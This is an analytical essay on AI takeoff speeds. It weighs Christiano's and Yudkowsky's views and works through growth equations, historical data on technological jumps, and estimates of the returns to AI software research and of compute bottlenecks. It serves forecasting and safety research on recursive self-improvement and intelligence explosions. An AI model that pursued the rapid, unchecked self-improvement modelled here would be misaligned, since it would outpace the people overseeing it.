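In the keyhole argument, the loop closes all at once, when an AI becomes able to redesign itself. Christiano disputed this in "Takeoff speeds" in 2018. He argued that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then considerably, and only then enormously, so the loop would close gradually.

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build, so it should come first. The second is that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would change the world almost as much. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great track record in technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because a slightly worse version can be nearly useless, like an aeroplane that can't quite leave the ground. The usual counterexample is the chimpanzee,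 to which Christiano replied that evolution had never selected for technology.

Christiano also said that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave like that, because a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is hugely different from one of 1.001. The outcomes do differ, since the first reaction dies out and the second keeps growing. But as Fermi's pile showed, a reaction just above the threshold can grow slowly, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a sudden change of pace.

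A gradual takeoff could be short. In the same exchange, Christiano said that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, doubling it again might take six months, and the next doubling three months. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year.

### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He likewise expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is growth of just under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling is growth of 19 percent a year, so the test is whether the economy goes through a period of intermediate growth before it doubles in a single year. Christiano put the chance that it would not at roughly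 one in three.

A takeoff that counts as "slow" under this test could still take an economy from 19 percent growth to 100 percent within a few years. Christiano also pointed out that a slow takeoff makes AI important sooner, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist.

World output is an awkward measure of AI progress, because a failed test would not prove that AI itself had jumped. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold growth at around 5 percent a year until an AI appeared that could ignore the rules. In that case, the economy would fail the test even if AI had been helping more and more with research for years. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who has modelled a takeoff in which AI gradually takes over research tasks, expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. That would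 also make output lag behind AI progress.

### Adding a gradual switch to the equation

The takeoff model mentioned on Rice's wiki comes from a 2020 essay, *Modelling Continuous Progress*, which changes how the feedback begins in an equation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose people apply a constant effort c, and the system's intelligence I nevertheless grows exponentially, as computing speed has. Recalcitrance must then be falling in proportion to 1/I, which gives

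dI/dt = cI

When the system can work on itself, its own intelligence adds to the effort:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

Once I is much larger than c, this is close to dI/dt = I², the same p = 2 case as in Yudkowsky's example of the engineers.

In Bostrom's scenario, progress switches from the first equation to the second when AI reaches a certain level. The 2020 model replaces the switch with a function f(I), the share of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself:

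dI/dt = (c + f(I)I)I

The share follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that often describes the spread of a new technology:

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The share is near 0 for weak systems and near 1 for very strong ones, and it passes one half at I_AGI, the level the essay identifies with artificial general intelligence. The parameter d sets how abruptly the share rises. If d is infinite, the curve becomes a step, as in Bostrom's scenario. If d is 0, the formula gives a share of one half at every level, which would mean strong feedback from the start. The essay's code instead sets the share to 0 in this case, to represent a world without self-improvement.

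A last parameter, s, multiplies f(I) and sets the overall strength of self-improvement. This s is unrelated to the earlier s for computer speed. At s = 5, an AI that can apply all its intelligence to itself contributes effort equal to five times its intelligence.

### The results

To compare its model with Christiano's test, the essay sets s = 5, c = 1 and I_AGI = 3, and starts the system at an intelligence of 1. It then treats intelligence as world output, an assumption it calls "irresponsible", and scales time so that output doubles every 23 years without self-improvement. In a gradual case, successive doublings take about nine years, four years and one year. In the sudden case, two doublings take 23 years each, and then one takes about a year "out of nowhere".

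Solving the equation for these settings gives much the same results, except that the second doubling takes 14 years instead of 23 because the sudden switch comes in the middle of it, at an intelligence of 3. The table adds an intermediate case, d = 0.8, which reproduces the essay's nine-year doubling.

| How the feedback begins | First three doublings (years) | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Time from I_AGI to infinity |
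|---|---|---|---|
| Very gradually (d = 0.8) | 9, 3.2, 0.9 | about 110% | 2.6 years |
| Fairly gradually (d = 2) | 17, 4.3, 0.8 | about 75% | 2.4 years |
| Suddenly (d infinite) | 23, 14, 0.8 | about 19% | 2.1 years |

Christiano's test requires growth of at least 100 percent in the third column. The first case passes and the sudden case fails badly. The middle case narrowly fails even though it has no jumps, so a takeoff can be continuous without being slow in Christiano's sense.

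The equation also reaches infinity sooner in the gradual case, taking 14 years at d = 0.8 compared with 39 years for the sudden switch. This fits Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff brings larger effects earlier. The gradual case is faster because it gives the weak systems some extra help and leaves the difficulty of reaching I_AGI unchanged. Yudkowsky rejected that comparison because the date at which superintelligence comes within reach also depends on which view of intelligence is right.

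### Continuous without being slow

In *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, Rice reads the model as an argument against a narrow window. That is correct as far as continuity goes, because every finite value of d gives a smooth curve and only an infinite one gives a break. But this is a weak kind of continuity. At d = 20, with the other settings unchanged, the share of intelligence that feeds back goes from 10 to 90 percent in about five months, which most people living through it would call a switch.

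The last column of the table matters more to anyone who wants time to respond after AI reaches I_AGI. Going from a sudden switch to a very gradual one adds only about half a year to that time, which depends mainly on s, the strength of the feedback. With a sudden switch, getting from I_AGI to infinity takes 2.1 years at s = 5, 9.5 years at s = 1 and 49 years at s = 0.1. At s = 0.1, even a sudden switch raises the growth rate by only 30 percent.

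Yudkowsky's keyhole argument was about duration, and the 2020 model barely affects it. However gradually the feedback begins, growth ends up at p = 2, well above the range of about 0.91 to 1.45 that gave a soft takeoff in the earlier test. A gradual start does provide warning, because growth rises above its old trend years before AI reaches I_AGI. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

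Davidson's forecasts also allow for continuous, quick takeoffs. He measures takeoff from the point where AI can readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to the point where it can do all of it. If AI reaches that end point by 2100, he puts the chance that takeoff lasts less than three months at about 10 percent, less than a year at 25 percent, less than three years at 50 percent, and less than ten years at 80 percent. For the move from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks, he gives only a 10 percent chance that it takes less than a year and a 70 percent chance that it takes less than ten, because research would start to speed up before the rest of the economy did.

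*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that a takeoff stays smooth only if something limits the rate of progress and people can't quickly remove that limit. A defender of smooth takeoff can say of any one easy source of improvement, such as more computing power, that developers will already have used it and that something else will hold them back. This can't be true of every source at once, so the defender eventually has to say which one is slow. The probabilities Davidson gives to longer takeoffs depend on there being such a limit. In the 2020 model, the only limits are the values chosen for c and s.

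The wiki also lists, with a question mark, a comment by Shlegeris (2019) as a possible counterargument to the narrow window. The comment is from *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question session on a forum for effective altruists. Rice doesn't say what the counterargument is. Rice recalls a remark that mathematics typically gives a soft takeoff. The 2020 model fits this remark if "soft" means continuous. If "soft" means lasting years or decades, whether the model fits depends on numbers that it doesn't supply.

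### What the model assumes

The essay calls its model very oversimplified, and some of the simplifications determine the outcome. The model starts gradually because it assumes a logistic curve. The essay justifies that curve by assuming that self-improvement is like most other technological capabilities, which Yudkowsky denies. The model therefore can't show that Christiano is right, but it does show what follows if he is, and that his view is consistent with an explosion at the end.

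Another problem is that the d = 0.8 case doesn't start from today's economy. On the first day, the AI already contributes 0.84 units of effort, against 1 unit from everyone else, and output is growing at about 5.5 percent a year. AI does increasingly help with AI research, as Ord notes, but world output still grows at about 3 percent. At d = 2, the AI's contribution starts lower, at 8 percent of the total, but that case narrowly fails Christiano's test. The essay reports that its settings were the second set tried, so they show that the equation can produce a slow takeoff, but not how often it would.

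The explosive growth at the end of Bostrom's equation also depends on his assumption about recalcitrance. He inferred from exponential progress under roughly constant effort that systems become easier to improve in proportion to their intelligence. But budgets for chip research rose greatly. If effort had grown as fast as ability, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance. Adding the AI's own effort would then give dI/dt = c + I, which is exponential growth that doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Bostrom acknowledged that returns might diminish, though he thought the record pointed to accelerating returns. The choice between these readings affects the length of takeoff far more than d does.

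### How often technologies jump

Whether d is large or small depends on how new abilities arrive, and there is some historical evidence on that. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), completed in 2020, collected 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, such as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

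| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. These jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, but the researchers treat that rate as a loose upper bound because they deliberately chose trends they expected to contain jumps. Many of the trends also cover centuries, and on average a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would be a 1 percent chance in any given decade. That average includes long periods when technology hardly changed, so it probably understates the rate for a busy modern field. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points.

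A separate count gives a similar impression. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. For comparison, the paper's author supposes that a third of those would also meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8 percent.

Two of the trends were in artificial intelligence. AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' progress in chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when deep learning arrived in 2012, though it had only two earlier years for comparison.

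The ten events are more informative than the rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one and looks for causes. Some seem to owe a lot to one person's ambition. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship built by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and lost money for years. Others happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner and 351 years ahead of the trend for military transport. Aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across.

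AI research could have a threshold like that. An AI might improve steadily at programming, mathematics and reading papers, yet be unable to run a research project from start to finish because it lacks one necessary skill. Once it acquired that skill, it could suddenly use all its other abilities for research, and d would be large. Christiano would reply that people can supply the missing skill in the meantime. A programming assistant that needs supervision can still save a researcher time, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across an ocean is no use for crossing it.

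Grace also notes that one of these jumps was predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. Anyone following both trends could have seen that the first missile to cross would beat the transatlantic speed record by a large margin, as one did in 1957.

### Changes of pace

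Counting jumps is still not quite the right comparison for the sudden case in the 2020 model, because the growth rate of intelligence jumps by a factor of 16 while intelligence itself grows continuously. The size of the discontinuity an observer would record depends on how often they measure. If developers released one new system a year, the first release after the switch would represent a jump of about 20 years. With monthly releases, the jump would be a little over one year.

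AI Impacts' data include several changes in the rate of progress. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 after them. The highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new class of ceramics raised the pace to 5.7. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Grace suggests that a new rate of progress is often the more basic event, and the jump is only its beginning. AI Impacts gives no overall count of such changes, so it is unclear how common they are, but they look like better precedents for Yudkowsky's argument than the jumps do.

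Whether progress appears to jump depends on the growth curve one expects, as ship sizes show. Measured against exponential or straight-line growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped ahead by ten years or more on eleven occasions between 1637 and 1876. But their size had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the warships made no jumps of ten years or more, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Ships did not keep growing along that curve. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

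### A loop with no precedent

Yudkowsky answers arguments from the history of technology by saying that this history contains no case of recursive self-improvement. He wrote that people can't read their own source code or make copies of themselves to test changes on. None of AI Impacts' 38 trends measures a technology that did its own research.

This weakens the base rate as a guide to what happens once AI does most of the research. It weakens Christiano's argument less, because that argument is mainly about the period before then. Until AI takes over the research, it is a product of human engineering, and its makers have the usual reasons to sell or use the worse versions first. The history of other technologies is therefore relevant to whether those versions will exist and be useful. Dismissing that history would require a reason to think half-capable research AI would be worth so little,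 and the novelty of the later stage isn't such a reason.

The lack of a precedent does not support a fast takeoff either. In its review of arguments for a jump, AI Impacts objects, much as Hanson did, that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. It says the case would be strong if there were a good reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if quantitative models, based on how the loop's variables affect one another now, predicted very fast growth.

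## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

The kind of quantitative model of the loop that AI Impacts asked for needs an equation with measurable constants. Economists already had one for research in general. When this equation is applied to AI, the location of the keyhole depends mainly on how much researchers duplicate one another's work and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Jones's equation

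The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of technology across a whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage keeps falling.

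Jones's model explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If β is above 0, steady growth requires more and more researchers, and technology ends up growing λ/β times as fast as their number. λ/β is called the returns ratio, r. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time the total research done so far doubles.

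Now let AI do the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed amount of computing power C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law from the earlier test of the keyhole, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

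Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes just under six months at β = 0.5 and about two and a half years at β = 1.

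The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but how much the doubling time changes with each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β. If r were 0.7 and there were no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the last, instead of 1.23 times.

Historically, labour grew along with technology, because better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. By that measure, the feedback loop was as strong as the one between Yudkowsky's engineers and their chips, but growth started so slowly that for almost all of that time nobody could have noticed it accelerating.

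### The knife-edge

Growth here is exactly exponential only if r = 1. Economists call this a knife-edge solution, because r could take any value and there is no reason to expect it to be exactly 1. Yudkowsky's keyhole argument has the same form.

As with p, a small departure from r = 1 changes little at first. If λ = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain takes about eleven months at r = 0.95, ten at r = 1 and nine at r = 1.05.

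People might also deliberately hold growth near the edge, as operators do with a reactor. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their report for Forethought, compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and dropped them as infections fell. People might similarly slow AI progress when it alarms them and speed it up when they grow impatient, or governments might aim for steady exponential growth. Both would require people to react faster than the AI improves.

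### Chess programs and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several ways of measuring r in *Estimating Idea Production*. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. This works well once both are growing exponentially at steady rates, but it can be very misleading before then.

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing each version needed to play at a given strength, and the research input by the number of tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and the ratio of these rates gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted a statistical version of Jones's equation to 255 data points, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This second estimate, the better of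 the two, is below 1, but it is too uncertain to rule out a value of 1 or slightly more.

The fitted values for Stockfish were λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. If AI research had the same exponents, p would be about 0.92, and each doubling would take only 6 percent longer than the last.

For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They used the number of people publishing papers in each field as the input. They started with possible values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and used the data to narrow that range.

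| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate is poorly supported. Its two-year doubling time is derived from Moore's law and a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues call all four results tentative, because a single rate of improvement can't show whether Jones's equation fits the field.

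More data doesn't always solve this. For the American economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, so r is about 0.27. But the two series rose so closely together that 67 years of figures contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. The researchers could not rule out that their measure of research had no effect on productivity. This is a serious gap for forecasts of AI takeoff, because the speed of a takeoff depends on λ − β, while data of this kind can only give a fairly good estimate of the ratio λ/β, and only if research does affect productivity.

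### Language models

Eth and Davidson took the computer vision figure as their main evidence and adjusted it. The figure covers only training efficiency. Companies also improve their models by fine-tuning them, giving them better tools and making them run faster, and these gains multiply the gains from training. They thought this might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4.

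They then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing fast, and they wanted to know what would happen if that growth stopped. These adjustments are judgment calls, and each is large enough to move an estimate of 1.4 across the threshold or far from it.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of the institute Epoch AI later estimated r directly for language models in two ways. When they used the number of published papers as the research input, the central estimate was higher than for computer vision, and the whole 90 percent interval was above 1.

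They also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 as the input. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and the number of staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, and compared the combined growth with that of training efficiency, which tripled each year. This gives an r of about 0.96. For the same technology, r therefore fell on different sides of the threshold depending on whether they counted papers or one company's resources.

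Neither measure counts all the research behind language models. Residual connections, a part of nearly every modern language model, come largely from work on computer vision, and OpenAI's engineers use academic papers that the company didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill think research outside the leading companies probably grew more slowly than research inside them. Including this outside research would lower the measured growth of research input and so raise the estimate of r.

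They also doubt that Jones's equation holds under the conditions it is now used to describe. It was designed for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

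Another problem is that A measures how many AI researchers a computer can run, not how clever they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making their successors smarter. That is reasonable if efficiency alone would be enough for an explosion. But if research needs abilities that the AIs lack, the model may be too optimistic, because it assumes they can do all of it.

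*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, better technology raises the research output of each unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the human tasks hold back the rest, growth depends on efficiency and also on how fast the human share shrinks, which none of the estimates of r above measures.

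### Scarce compute

Most AI research consists of running experiments, which need computing power, or compute. If AI labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, the new researchers may spend much of their time waiting for compute.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often assume that research output is proportional to labour raised to one power and compute raised to another, with the two powers adding up to 1. More labour then always helps, but by less than if compute grew too. If the power on compute is two thirds, as in the estimate for OpenAI, the power on labour is one third, so r is multiplied by one third. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r below 1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling would take 1.20 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

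The bottleneck could be tighter than that. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which compute puts a ceiling on progress:

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is the effective research input, L is labour and K is compute for experiments, each set to 1 at the start. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ). An unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore speed up software progress about 30-fold at ρ = −0.2, but only twofold at ρ = −1.

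Even such a ceiling allows a lot of progress. If efficiency doubles every six months before automation, a 30-fold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about six days. Research input then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so at β = 0.5 each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. A thousandfold gain would take about 15 months. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense and still leave people only a year or so to react.

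There is little evidence on the value of ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate for leading AI companies, using data on research compute and wages. It reports the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A high σ means that a company can easily replace compute with labour, and a σ of 0 means that it can't replace any. In the baseline model, labour was a good substitute for compute. In another model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about 0, which would mean that adding AI researchers brings almost no gain without more compute.

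Whitfill and Wu got these opposite answers by making different assumptions about what counts as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more efficient software lets them run more tests on the same machines, and the number of experiments grows along with the supply of AI labour. If they have to test ideas on models near the size of the best ones, each experiment uses a large share of the machines, however efficient the software is.

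Forethought's report gives several reasons to expect the first of these. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. They could concentrate on methods that need little compute to test, such as better prompts. These are plausible ways to save compute, but past researchers had reasons to use them too, and nobody knows how much further they can go. It is also easier to predict how a known method will behave at a larger scale than to find out from small models which new method will work best there.

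Besides a shortage of compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of data, of human labour for the tasks AI can't do, and of compute for running AI researchers and training new models. Each could reduce how much a more capable AI speeds up further improvement.

But compute is unlikely to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, which can happen even if the returns to software research alone are below 1.

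In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Six years is long enough for the takeoff to count as soft by LessWrong's definition, at least until its last part.

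Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. The loops that run through factories are the most likely to accelerate, but they also take longer to respond.

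### The keyhole in terms of r

The estimates of r are not clearly above or below 1. For the narrow-range claim, whether r exceeds 1 matters less than the range of r that would give a gradual takeoff. In the earlier test, a takeoff was soft if capability took one to ten years to rise from 10 times to 1,000 times the level it had when AI took over the research. The table expresses that test in values of r, with λ = 0.7. The last column shows how much of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, would give a soft takeoff.

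| Doubling time when AI takes over | Values of r that give a soft takeoff | Share of the range 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.89 to 2.8 | 74% |
| Six months | 0.75 to 1.65 | 60% |
| Two months | 0.61 to 1.03 | 28% |
| One month | 0.55 to 0.85 | 20% |

Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency was doubling every six months in 2025. If it is still doubling at that rate when AI takes over the research, the keyhole covers most of the values they consider plausible, and Yudkowsky's claim that a gradual takeoff would need a lucky coincidence fails. But Eth and Davidson expect the arrival of millions of AI researchers to cut the doubling time to perhaps a month or two. Most of those values would then give a takeoff too fast to be soft.

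That would vindicate Yudkowsky's warning about speed, though for a different reason from the one he gave. The takeoff would be fast mainly because AI labour had already made progress fast at the start, and it wouldn't have to accelerate afterwards. With an initial doubling time of one month and an r of 0.9, progress slows from the first day, which economists would call a fizzle, but the hundredfold gain still takes less than a year.

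The values in the table are based on a constant r, but r can't stay constant forever. At the physical limits of what a fixed set of computers can do, r must be 0. If it starts above 1, it will pass through 1 on the way down, and progress will stop accelerating at that point. Eth and Davidson, like Yudkowsky, think a lot of progress could come before the limits matter.

Forecasts that account for all this give substantial probability to intermediate gains. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it will compress more than ten. Their estimates imply about a 40 percent chance of a gain between three and ten years, which makes it about as likely as a smaller gain and twice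 as likely as a larger one.

Better estimates will probably have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, and testing how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones. They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, since a software explosion is less likely if much of it does. One reader of their article doubted that such studies would add much to existing research, and preferred work on what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for far more examples than a person. The experiments would measure how fast research goes once AI can do it, while studies of particular tasks would measure how close AI is to being able to do it, which affects the initial pace of takeoff.

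## Feedback loops that take time to complete

The estimates of r go into an equation that assumes a software improvement makes every AI researcher more productive as soon as one of them finds it. In practice, a company often has to train a new model, test it and deploy it first, which can take months. In August 2026, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, worked out how this delay affects an intelligence explosion. In the power-law equation, growth is singular whenever p is above 1. If each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, singular growth is much harder to get, and growth is normally faster than exponential but always finite.

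### Between exponential and singular growth

Ord first drops the assumption of a power law and writes dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that links capability to its rate of growth. Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A increases. To find out whether it is also singular, one adds up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

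t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular. Under a power law, growth is both faster than exponential and singular whenever p is above 1, so the two properties are easy to confuse.

They come apart in the equation

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. But log A grows only exponentially, so both log A and A stay finite at every date. If time is in years and A starts at 10, A reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

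Multiplying by log log A as well makes growth even faster but still never infinite, and one can keep adding further logarithms in this way. But the zone is narrow, since growth is singular if f(A) is A^1.001 or A(log A)^1.01. In Ord's example of growth within the zone, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord later discovered that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had defended the same equation on the same grounds in 2003, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord accepts that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of the zone. If real feedback were continuous, he would regard the possibility of such growth as little more than a footnote.

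### Growth in steps

Real feedback loops run in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. These are too short for most people to notice, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

Suppose that each step adds A² to an AI's capability, starting from 2. The first step adds 4, the second adds 36, and the sequence runs

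2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, but the sequence never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The continuous equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity halfway through the first step.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Growth can't be singular if this time stays constant or has any lower limit above zero, however large the gains become. The generation time differs from the doubling time. In the sequence above, the doubling time falls by nearly half with every step and approaches zero, while the generation time stays constant.

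Singular growth requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord takes an example from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If AIs do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and think faster with every new generation of computers, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so all the doublings together would take four years. Yudkowsky's engineers, who ran on their own chips, followed the same kind of schedule.

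Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite time even if their speeds don't grow exponentially. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times, they all fit into about 3.3 years. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is 10 times as fast, the total time has no limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number. Even then, more than 12,000 generations would fit into the first twenty years.

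Ord's theorem sets two conditions for singular growth. The generation times must have a finite sum, and capability must grow without limit. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as he shows with two extreme cases. Growth is not singular if the nth trip takes 1/n units of time, even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A, but it is singular if the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A.

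Suppose the first trip takes a day and A starts at 1. In the non-singular process, A passes a 620-digit number in just over two days. In the singular process, A takes about 90 days to grow by 230, then goes to infinity in the next ten days. "Singular" describes only how a curve ends, so a non-singular process could put people in far more danger than a singular one.

AI progress can involve a delay even when companies release many improvements at different times, making overall progress look smooth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) adds a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that the AIs doing research today run on software from some months ago. It proves that any such delay removes the singularity. During each period as long as the delay, the research workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so it can make only finite progress. In the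 paper's worked example, r is 1.386 and capability would reach infinity in less than 17 months without a delay. With a three-month delay, capability is finite at every date, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately. For example, an AI can rewrite its scaffold (the instructions and tools around the model) in seconds. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. That seems likely, but it is a judgment about AI engineering that neither theorem supports.

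### A floor on generation time

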